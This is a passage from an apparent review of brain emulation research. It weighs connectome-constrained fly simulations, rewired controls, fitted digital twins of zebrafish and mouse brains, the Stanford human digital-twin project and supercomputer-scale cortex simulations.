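Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. When the neurons' properties are unknown, a connectome often does not determine the dynamics of a recurrent network (one with loops). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work showing that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) found that even for networks without loops, researchers need to know more about the neurons before they can tell from a wiring diagram what the network cannot compute.

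Ideally, those recordings would come from the animal whose brain was later scanned, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that datasets combining wiring and activity from one individual are exceptionally rare.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of information to determine the constants: what the circuit is for. They modelled the pathways that detect visual motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that the wiring repeats identically across the eye and that all neurons of a type share constants. They also gave each pair of connected types its own value for the strength of one synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the wiring diagram.

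They trained those 734 numbers to make the model detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. A small trained network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received only their activity at the present instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or darkening, and the typical prediction across the versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the first direction-sensitive neurons in the fly's visual pathway. With the real wiring but random constants, the models still predicted responses to brightening and darkening accurately but predicted direction sensitivity poorly. Sorting the cells into three types (excitatory,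 inhibitory and mixed) did about as badly as random constants. One set of constants for every neuron may therefore be good enough for the feeding circuit but too crude for motion detection.

The wiring and the task together still didn't fully determine how cells in the model would respond. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. T4c preferred upward motion in some trained versions of the model, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward versions and 5.316 for the downward ones, a difference of less than half a percent. In the downward versions, two cell types that feed into T4c had swapped roles. Recording from T4c alone would rule these versions out.

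The researchers think their method worked partly because each fly neuron connects to few others. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, trying to recover each unit's responses from the wiring and the task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the recovered responses had a median correlation of 0.85 with the true ones. At 80%, the median fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density, so synapse counts are useful even when noisy.

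### The rewired control

When a simulated fly brain does something lifelike, the cause might be the measured wiring, a general feature such as the network's size or its balance of excitation and inhibition, or something the programmers added. To distinguish the wiring from the other possible causes, researchers run the same simulation with the connections scrambled.

Minnick and colleagues scramble the connections by swapping their targets. If neuron A excites B through 40 synapses and C inhibits D through 10, the rewired network might have A exciting D through 40 and C inhibiting B through 10. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and each outgoing connection keeps its sign and synapse count. If the rewired network does as well as the original, then which neurons connect to which doesn't explain the behaviour.

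*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* presented an early model with 20,089 neurons and included a comparison with shuffled connections. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their own model, keeping only the overall distribution. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run of the unshuffled network and in only 1 of 100 shuffled ones.

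A lifelike video without this comparison shows little, because the viewer can't tell what produced the behavior. If the demonstration includes a trained part, its builders need to retrain that part on the rewired network for just as long. Otherwise they are comparing a trained system with an untrained one.

Beating the rewired network doesn't prove that every detail of the wiring matters, because rewiring scrambles the large-scale layout as well as the fine connections. It might connect smell neurons directly to leg muscles, for example. Lappalainen and colleagues made a stricter comparison by giving some models only the average connectivity between cell types. Even after training, these models predicted neural activity poorly, so the connections between individual neurons mattered, at least in that circuit.

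### Fifteen pathways from the brain and nerve cord

The October 2026 preprint by Minnick and colleagues is the broadest test of an untuned connectome so far. They kept Shiu's equations and constants but used the BANC connectome, which includes the nerve cord. Before putting the network in a body, they chose 15 pathways whose role biologists already know and wrote down the criteria for success. The target neuron had to respond, its response had to match what happens in the animal, and that response had to shrink by more than half in the rewired network.

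| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met the preset criterion (7) | sugar and bitter taste; looming detectors that trigger escape (one type alone, and two types together); two steering pathways; a command for grooming with the front legs |
| Passed only under altered conditions, or in part (3) | the giant fibre's signal for take-off; a third steering neuron; a neuron for forward walking, which had the opposite effect to the one expected |
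| Responded, but the model couldn't show the direction (1) | backward walking |
| Failed (4) | sugar taste on the legs; a weak drive to one type of looming detector; two other visual pathways |

One of the failed visual pathways shows why the control is useful. Its target responded, but too much of the response remained after rewiring to attribute it to the specific connections.

Success depended largely on the share of the target neuron's incoming synapses that a pathway supplied. Every tested pathway to an identified neuron worked at some level of drive if it supplied at least about 2% of them, and all those that supplied 0.03% or less failed. The 2% figure depends on the model's constants, but it is a prediction experimenters can test.

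Constants tuned on one connectome gave a much weaker response in the other. In the BANC model, the sugar drive that Shiu and colleagues had used to tune their model produced no spikes in MN9, and twice that drive produced fewer than two a second. The two flies may really differ, or BANC's synapse detection may miss connections.

**The missing gap junction.** In a real fly, a spike in the giant fibre makes the animal jump. The two giant fibres connect to the take-off motor neurons through only 13 chemical synapses in total. Most of the signal passes through gap junctions, which the connectome does not record, so Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was equivalent to 104 synapses, and it responded to every spike at 208 or more. The calculated threshold for a single volley, 162 synapses, falls between the two.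 Below that threshold, one spike isn't enough, but several in quick succession can add up.

**Reversed steering.** The two steering pathways counted as successes because activating them on one side increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side. In the simulated body, this lengthens the strides on that side and turns the fly away from it, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Real steering neurons seem to work partly by reducing activity on their own side, but a silent network has no activity to reduce. When the researchers gave the network constant background input, some of the steering was correct. With the fly's smell receptors active, one neuron turned the fly correctly when activated on either side, and another did so only when activated on the right.

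### A smell circuit that would not switch off

The network's response to odours was also wrong. In a fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, so different odours produce clearly different patterns. In the simulation, each of two test odours activated 68% of these cells, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both.

A feedback loop with too much gain caused this. Before smell signals reach the Kenyon cells, they pass through the antennal lobe, where two groups of neurons excite each other. When the simulation began with no activity, the circuit stayed silent until a weak input switched it on. It then kept going after the input ended, with 67% of the Kenyon cells active. In a living fly, much of the excitation in this loop travels through gap junctions, and inhibition between smell channels dominates. The model treated every chemical synapse of the loop's neurons as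 full-strength excitation.

Minnick and colleagues multiplied the output of this one class of cells by a range of factors and selected 0.15, using a rule they had set beforehand. At that setting, 6.1% of the Kenyon cells responded to an odour. The transmitter classifier had also labelled a cell called APL as excitatory, although experiments show that it inhibits the Kenyon cells. This error was only part of the problem, because correcting the sign of APL on its own reduced the share of active cells only from 68% to 42%.

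Most of this study was untuned, but to get a realistic response to smells, the researchers had to adjust one number to match recordings from living flies.

### Finding food in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly's body. The fly had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas, most of them with walls in the way. They simulated 20 flies with the same connectome but different random input.

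| Version | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired network | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The difference between 95% and 18% is large, and every intact fly did better than every rewired one. But how much this shows about the wiring depends on how much the network contributed to the behaviour, and hand-written rules contributed a lot. One rule set the sensory neurons' firing rates from the strength of the odour and the approach of large shapes. Another set the size of each leg's steps from the activity of the leg motor neurons, while the body model's own walking program moved the legs.

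The turning rule matters most. The program compared the odour on the fly's left and right, which shows which side the smell is on, and multiplied the result by a single number read from 104 neurons at the output of the mushroom body. The fly turned towards the odour if the number was positive and away if it was negative. The network's output therefore determined whether the fly approached the smell, and how strongly, but the program worked out where the smell was. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

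They also replaced the number with a constant. In a smaller arena with three sources behind a wall, flies without a mushroom body found none of the sources, but they found all three every time when the number was fixed at 0.7. Rewired flies with the number fixed at 1.44 found an average of 2.55. For this task, one fixed positive value can replace the mushroom body.

The scale of that number probably also widened the gap between the measured and the rewired network. The researchers divided both networks' raw output by a constant set from the intact network's activity. The rewired network's output neurons fired about twenty times less, so its number was 0.11 instead of 1.41. Most of those output neurons count as votes for approach, so even scrambled activity tends to give a positive number. With a constant set from its own activity, the rewired network might have reached most of the sources.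 The comparison shows that the measured wiring carries a strong smell signal through four layers of connections, and that scrambling them almost destroys the signal. It is much weaker evidence that the wiring contains a method for getting round a wall.

Minnick and colleagues also tested whether the fly needed its senses. They recorded the commands sent to the legs during a successful run, then turned the fly 30 degrees at the start and replayed the same commands, ignoring the network. These flies reached 2% of the sources in each arena on average, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle with their senses working. The replay was almost certain to fail, because a route rotated by 30 degrees misses a target 25 millimetres away by about 13 millimetres, and a fly had to come within 2.5 millimetres to count. The result confirms that the fly was steering by feedback, but the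 hand-written turning rule would supply that feedback even if a constant replaced the number from the network.

The evidence from the pathway tests is stronger because it doesn't depend on the odour rule.

The researchers also deleted neurons to see how much damage the fly could take. After they removed a random 20%, it still found 2.5 of the three sources on average. Removing just the 1% with the most synapses left it unable to walk properly or find any. If other brains work like this, mistakes in an emulation's most connected cells would do far more harm than mistakes scattered at random.

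### Learning to avoid a smell

In real flies, pairing an odour with punishment releases dopamine, which weakens synapses from the Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens these synapses in the simulation, along with an artificial punishment signal. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour. After six training episodes, they turned away from it and none reached it.

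But in the unmodified network, simulated flies that received the punishment signal without the odour later avoided the odour as strongly as flies that had received both together, because most of the Kenyon cells were firing all the time. After the adjustment to the antennal lobe, only flies that had received the odour and the punishment together avoided it. A mistake in one class of synapse had therefore produced a general change in behaviour instead of learning about a particular smell.

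The result also depended on how the researchers read the output. When they added up the spikes of all 104 output neurons, instead of subtracting the "avoid" neurons from the "approach" neurons, the synapses weakened but at least 19 of 20 flies still went to the odour. The subtraction has good experimental support, since activating some of these neurons attracts real flies and activating others repels them, but the modellers chose it and did not derive it from the wiring diagram.

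### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, after the male connectome was released, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault looked for the code behind them and concludes that most of the demonstrations whose source he found don't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, so it was making little use of what it saw.

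Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as with the simulated fly that walked on a worm's wiring, or trained the connectome's own connections. Mineault enjoys these projects but thinks that in them "the connectome is beside the point". He still considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem. Minnick's fly, which appeared the following month, is an attempt at such a loop without training the link to the body.

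The same questions apply to the fly demonstration given in March 2026 by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that a member of the Shiu team has joined. To judge how much such a demonstration depends on the wiring, a viewer needs to know which links between brain and body the builders wrote or trained, and how well a rewired brain performs with the same links.

Success with flies may also be a poor guide to what would work for people. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. Shiu's model could use the same strength for every synapse because the pathways he tested are largely innate. Copying what a person has learned would require a much better way to estimate synapse strengths than counting synapses.

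## Fish and mouse: models fitted to recorded activity

Some researchers avoid having to estimate synapse strengths from a scan. They record many neurons in a living animal and train an artificial network to predict the recordings, without using data on the animal's wiring. The fitted model is often called a digital twin.

The two routes use recordings differently. Shiu's fly model had only one adjustable constant, so experiments on living flies could test it. A fitted model may have millions of adjustable numbers, and training sets all of them to reduce the error on the recordings. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) calls purely data-driven models "black boxes" and models built from biophysics "white boxes". Lappalainen's fly model is a grey box, because its wiring was measured and training adjusted the unknown constants.

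A black-box model can predict neural activity well without reproducing what causes it. Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, and its signal reaches A slightly earlier. A model trained only on recordings of A and B will use A's activity to predict B's accurately. If an experimenter then silences A, the model predicts that B will go quiet too, but B keeps firing because C still drives it. Recording C as well would solve this case, but in general several different networks can fit the same passive recordings, just as several sets of constants can fit the same connectome.

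### Predicting half a minute of a fish's brain activity

A zebrafish larva is transparent, which makes it the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record activity across the brain cell by cell. Lueckmann and colleagues did this for two hours in one six-day-old fish. Its neurons carried a protein that glows when calcium rises, and a microscope scanned the brain layer by layer about once every 0.9 seconds. Software extracted the brightness of 71,721 cells.

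The researchers held the fish in place and projected images beneath it. There were nine conditions, including light and dark flashes, rotating stripes and complete darkness. In the first condition, a striped pattern moved backwards whenever the fish tried to swim, which the researchers detected from electrical signals in its tail. In most of the other conditions, the fish's attempts to swim did not change what it saw.

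ZAPBench (Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark) uses this recording to compare how well models predict neural activity. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict every neuron's brightness in the next 32 images, which cover about 29 seconds. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded brightness. Eight of the nine conditions provide both training and test data, from different stretches of time, and the ninth is used only for testing.

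Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the stimulus.

The trained models mostly beat both baselines, though sometimes only narrowly. Given four seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the 29 seconds. That baseline was especially strong when the stimulus followed a regular cycle, as in the flash condition, where light and dark alternated every 30 seconds. Given four minutes of activity, the models did better on later images, and the stimulus baseline was no longer competitive.

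One of the simplest models, Time-Mix, gives the most useful result for judging emulation. It predicts each neuron's activity from only that neuron's own past, using the same fitted rule for every neuron. When given four minutes of activity, it made some of the best predictions, about as good as those of models that could combine information from many neurons. Yet it can't have reproduced how the brain's neurons affect one another, since no neuron in the model affects any other.

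Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the other models made poor use of information from neighbouring neurons. The recording method may be partly responsible. An image every 0.9 seconds is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest spiking in zebrafish, so much of the signalling between neurons is not recorded.

The model that did best when given four seconds of activity worked directly on the three-dimensional video and had 18 million adjustable weights. Working on the video keeps spatial information that is lost when software reduces each cell to a single brightness value. The model's lead was largest for the next image. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach in more detail.

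### When a flat line beats a realistic model

The scoring rule can also favor the wrong kind of model. Suppose a neuron is active 30% of the time, at unpredictable moments, and its brightness is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.3. A model that is active 30% of the time at its own random moments behaves just like the neuron, but it disagrees with the recording 42% of the time, so its average error is 0.42, which is worse than the error of the model that is never active.

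The realistic model would do better instead under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding scores for models that predict a range of possible futures, and checks on whether predicted activity fluctuates as real activity does.

The researchers also don't know how well a perfect model would score. Some error is unavoidable because transmitter release is partly random, neuromodulator levels change without being measured, and the fish may smell or hear things the experimenters don't control. A small lead over a baseline could therefore mean that the models are poor or that little more of the activity can be predicted.

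The errors clustered in certain parts of the brain and tended to be larger in the pallium, a region at the top front that probably contributes to learning and memory. Lueckmann and colleagues also expect models trained on this fish to predict other fish less well, because wiring differs between individuals.

### The wiring of the same fish

After the recording, the team imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. This is the first attempt to pair whole-brain activity with whole-brain wiring in one vertebrate. By March 2025, software had traced the cells and specialists were correcting its mistakes. The images contain about 190,000 cell bodies, including glia.

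Matching the two datasets is a substantial task. A preliminary alignment placed about 45,000 cells within 10 micrometres of a reference point. Ten micrometres is more than the width of a typical cell body in a larva, so some cells could still be confused with their neighbours.

In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that researchers had imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains in this way and that proofreading was still under way. The contest results so far therefore come from models fitted without the fish's wiring. Once it is available, modellers can build a network with one unit per neuron and only the measured connections, and test whether it beats Time-Mix. If it doesn't, the likely explanations are slow recordings, missing chemistry, or a poor choice of model neuron.

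### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

According to the Allen Institute's podcast *Lab Notes*, a 1979 Scientific American article said it was impossible to obtain the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published something close to this for the visual cortex of one mouse. More than 150 scientists took part, according to Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*.

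The researchers first recorded calcium signals in about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The dataset falls short of the 1979 wish because people have checked only a small share of the traced fibres, and because calcium signals follow spikes slowly and indirectly.

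Alongside the map, the team published a fitted model. The laboratory of Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, recorded brain activity in mice as they watched hours of action films, including *Mad Max* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*). It then trained one large network on recordings from several mice. Adapting this network to a new mouse took relatively little extra data, and the adapted version is that mouse's digital twin. A network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to particular uses is called a foundation model.

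The twin predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to types of stimuli absent from its training videos, such as drifting dots and noise patterns. According to The Debrief's *The "Holy Grail" of Neuroscience?*, no earlier model had done this so precisely.

### Accuracy scores and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually score a model like this by the correlation between its predicted response and the recorded one. As with spike prediction, even a perfect model would score below 1, because responses to the same clip vary from one showing to the next. The highest achievable score is called the noise ceiling, and modellers often divide the raw score by it.

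Suppose part of a neuron's response repeats each time the clip plays, with a variance of 1, and the rest changes from one showing to the next, with a variance of 3. A model that predicts the repeating part perfectly explains a quarter of the total variance, so its correlation with the response to a single showing is the square root of 1/4, or 0.5, which is the ceiling. A model with a raw correlation of 0.4 reaches 80% of that ceiling.

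Experimenters estimate the ceiling by playing the clip more than once. In this example, the responses to two showings have a correlation of 0.25, so the ceiling for a single showing is the square root of that, 0.5. Averaging over ten showings reduces the variance of the changing part to 0.3 and raises the ceiling to about 0.88. The same model would then score 0.70. Raw scores from experiments with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

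The ceiling counts as noise any activity that doesn't repeat across showings of a clip. Some of this activity is random, but some comes from the mouse's alertness, its movements, and what its brain was doing before the clip began. In the example, a model at 100% of the ceiling still leaves three quarters of the variance in a single showing unexplained. An emulation would have to produce that activity too, at least in a realistic form, so a score close to the ceiling is weak evidence that a model is close to being an emulation.

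### Who connects to whom

MICrONS has activity and wiring from the same mouse, so researchers could check the twin against anatomy it was not trained on. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the twin predicted the locations and cell types of thousands of neurons and connections between them, and that the team verified the predictions in the electron-microscope images.

A companion study by Ding and colleagues (2025), *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the twin to measure how similar neurons' responses are. It found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. The pattern held within and between layers of the cortex and between visual areas, including for connections running back from later areas to earlier ones.

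Two neurons can be similar in the feature they respond to, such as an edge at a certain angle, or in the part of the scene they respond to. Ding and colleagues used the twin to separate these two kinds of similarity. Only similarity of feature predicted connections beyond what would be expected from how close the two cells' fibres run. They also found that the neurons receiving signals from one cell resemble one another more than the tendency of similar pairs to connect alone would explain.

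These results show that the twin captured something real about the tissue, since a curve fit unrelated to the circuit would be unlikely to predict its anatomy. But the rule is only a tendency and doesn't specify which pairs of neurons connect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of neuron pairs whose fibres come close are connected, with 14% connected in the more similar half of the pairs and 6% in the less similar half. This rule would be easy to detect in a large dataset. But recording which pairs connect would take about 0.456 bits per pair with the rule and 0.469 without it, a saving of about 3%. A wiring rule of this strength would only slightly shorten the description of the brain, and someone building an emulation from activity alone would still have to guess nearly all the connections.

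### Telling a copy from a curve-fit

Four kinds of test can distinguish a model that has captured causes from one that has captured patterns in its training data.

| Test | Fish models on ZAPBench | Mouse digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of stimulus | one unseen condition, with mixed results | passed for several kinds of video |
| Silencing or activating cells | not tested | not tested |
| Long runs on the model's own output | not tested | not tested |
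| Learning | not tested | not tested |

One test of the fish models used a condition absent from their training data, in which the left and right halves of the fish's view turned light or dark. The video model predicted the next image better than the other models did, but not later images. One model did badly because it relied on a description of the stimulus, and this stimulus was unlike those in its training data. The mouse twin passed a harder version of the test, though all the stimuli were still visual.

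**Silencing cells** is the most direct test of whether a model captures causes. The current mouse twin can't pass it, because the recorded neurons are the network's outputs and don't drive one another. Deleting one changes nothing else in the model, whereas silencing a real neuron affects the cells it contacts. Models built from wiring have an advantage here, as Shiu's feeding tests showed.

An emulation must run forward from its own last state, since there is no recording of the future to correct it. The fish models instead predict each of the next 32 images directly from recorded activity. If they had to use their own predictions as input, small errors could accumulate until the activity died away or grew without limit. A fair test would run a model for hours and check that it still produces fish-like activity, without requiring it to match any particular recording.

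**Learning.** In one condition of the fish recording, the strength of the visual feedback from swimming switched every 30 seconds, and the fish adapted by changing how hard it swam. But the switches followed a fixed schedule, so a model could predict much of the resulting activity from the rhythm alone. A proper test of learning would teach the animal something new after the model was trained, give the model the same experience, and compare how the two change. In the networks tested on fish and mice, the weights stay fixed once training ends.

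### A digital twin of the human brain

In November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project to build a foundation model of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford declined to say how much they are giving. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

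The project will use two kinds of scanner. Functional MRI with a very strong magnet (7 tesla) measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. It locates activity to within about a millimetre but follows it slowly. A wearable magnetoencephalography (MEG) helmet measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. It follows activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. The first participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe their experiences. The team will use the scanners one after the other, so they won't record the same moment with both.

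Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes plans to test the model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data, and against simpler baselines. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor on the project, told Chan that the project also aims to predict where to intervene in a diseased brain to restore its health. That would be a version of the silencing test applied to brain regions.

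These data are much coarser than single neurons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and the MRI scanner records roughly one number for all of them. If half the neurons in that volume respond to faces and the other half to houses, the scanner may record the same signal for a picture of a face as for a picture of a house.

The project's designers respond with what they call the super-resolution modeling hypothesis, which proposes that a model matching MRI data, MEG data and behaviour all at once should recover finer detail than any of these measurements, comparable to recordings made inside the skull. Combining the measurements rules out some possibilities that each alone would allow. But the fish recording followed 71,721 cells individually, and a model with no interaction between neurons still fitted it about as well as the other models. It is hard to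 see how MRI and MEG signals, which average over tens of thousands of cells, could determine the connections among those cells.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes the project as one of several well-funded attempts, including Meta's and Neuralink's, to repeat with brain data what worked for language models. Meta says its model TRIBE v2, fitted to MRI recordings of more than 700 volunteers, predicts the responses of people it was not trained on. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

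Existing human twins are coarser still. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes an international team's models, which were fitted to the MRI scans of 6,986 people and had only 90 regions per brain. Models fitted to individuals matched their activity 12% better, on average, than models fitted to groups. The team also checked the models against anatomy they had not used for fitting, much as the mouse researchers did. The correlation between the models' excitability settings and the amount of grey matter averaged 0.266, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance.

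Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that the detail of the measurements limits how faithful a digital twin of a brain can be, however large the computer. In their review, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a true twin represents one living person and changes as new measurements of that person arrive. Electron microscopy can't follow a living brain, so they expect such twins to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types and whole-brain scans. Such a twin would have one person's large-scale anatomy, but most of its individual connections would come from averages over other people.

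## Cortex-sized simulations, the cost of human scale and expert estimates

Supercomputers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mammalian brain, so modellers have taken the connections in these networks from averages, MRI scans or random numbers. A simulation can therefore match a brain in size but have very little else in common with it.

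### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 and prioritized detail over size. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) describes the project's early computer as four black boxes, each about the size of a refrigerator, that together performed 22.8 trillion operations a second.

The project's best-known result, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015), simulated 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Every neuron was a compartmental model with a realistic branching shape. The researchers sorted recorded cells into 207 types and placed digital copies in a virtual block of tissue. Software then found where one cell's axon came close to another cell's dendrite. There were far more of these places than real tissue has synapses,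 so the software kept only enough to match measured averages, such as the number of synapses per connection.

The result was a plausible arrangement for a rat of that age, but not a map of any particular rat's cortex, which would have required a scan like the one MICrONS later made of mouse cortex. The team reports that the simulated tissue reproduced the results of many experiments on brain slices and living animals without further tuning. Its activity also switched sharply between synchronised bursts and irregular firing as the level of calcium around the cells changed. These results concern only the properties of tissue, since an isolated block of cortex has no behaviour to compare with a rat's. Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire.

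Markram (2012) suggested that digital brains might represent the whole brain by 2020. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programmes, and the German radio station Deutschlandfunk (2013) reported that a simulation of the human brain was due within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management. The project then replaced its leadership and shifted towards building shared tools.

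The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, brain-inspired computers and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software, but not a simulated human brain. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model that shows the scale the project reached. The model represents one hemisphere of human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, while a real hemisphere has about 8 billion neurons. It includes one square millimetre of tissue from each cortical area.

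Pronold and colleagues built this model and compared it with electrical recordings and MRI scans from people. It reproduced some features of both when the connections between areas were strong enough. The result is modest, but several much larger simulations have not been compared as directly with living human brains.

### A mouse cortex with detailed cells

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had nearly 10 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

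The model's cell properties came from the Allen Cell Types Database and its wiring from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, according to University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The atlas shows how strongly one brain region projects to another but not which cells connect, so it can set only the average strength of the connections between the model's 86 regions.

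The announcement calls the model a "virtual copy" of the mouse cortex, but Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only rough sensory input. The film that accompanies the Allen Institute's version of the announcement shows the simulated cortex at rest. Neither the announcement nor Arkhipov's interview includes a comparison with recordings from a mouse.

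*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an older simulation, run on IBM's C2 simulator, with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses on each, or about 50 billion synapses in all. It had nearly twice as many synapses as the Fugaku model and ran on a far smaller machine. Most of Fugaku's extra computing power was used to simulate the detail inside the cells.

Arkhipov expects that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But with 600 times as many neurons and the same work per neuron, simulating one second of brain activity would take more than five hours.

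### Networks with billions of simple neurons

Other groups have used simple point neurons so that they could simulate larger networks. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2013) announced a simulation on its K computer. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a network of 86 billion neurons in 2024. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues worked out how to fit a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). Feng, Lyu and colleagues used LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen (*CerebroSim*, 2026).

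| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of wiring | Speed | Comparison with a real brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | random | 2,400 times slower than life | none |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | MRI scan of one person | 120 times slower | fitted to that person's MRI signals |
| Jülich, largest run, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | random | slower than life | none |
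| Jülich, projected for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | random | not yet run | none |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | MRI averages and random draws | reported only in operations per second | none |

The Jülich figure of 20 billion neurons is an extrapolation. To estimate the memory and set-up time for a huge network, Golosio and colleagues had four processors each build their share as if thousands of others were building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit in memory, but it doesn't simulate any spikes. Tangermann nevertheless wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had demonstrated the network could be scaled up and run on JUPITER.

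Even the projected network, with 100 trillion connections, might have fewer than a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues equate 35 trillion connections with about 10% of those in the human cortex, which implies a total of around 350 trillion. By that estimate, the projected network would have less than a third of the cortex's connections.

In their test network, each neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons picked at random, so the network has no visual areas, speech areas or memories. They also ran a more realistic model of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque, with 4 million neurons, 15 times slower than real time. They checked its spike statistics against those from an earlier version of their own software, which was a sensible way to find programming errors but couldn't reveal errors in how the model represents the monkey's brain.

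Full-size simulations are still worth pursuing because shrinking a network changes its activity. If a modeller shrinks a network tenfold but keeps 10,000 inputs per neuron, the inputs come from a smaller pool, so any two neurons share more of them and tend to fire together more often. Cutting the number of inputs instead changes how much each neuron's total input fluctuates. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, says that large networks do qualitatively different things from small ones. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex accepts that simulations can be the size of a brain, but told the same reporters that "we can't make simulations of the brain".

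The Fudan team wired its model using a scan of one team member's brain, in which each measured point covers a huge number of cells. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. It had fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, which is a fifth to a tenth of the real number according to Asimov Press. Lu and colleagues (2024), who built the model, report a high correlation between its output and the blood-oxygen signals from the scanner. But they had adjusted its parameters to follow those signals, so the correlation has the same weakness as the accuracy scores of other fitted models.

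### Connections made to order

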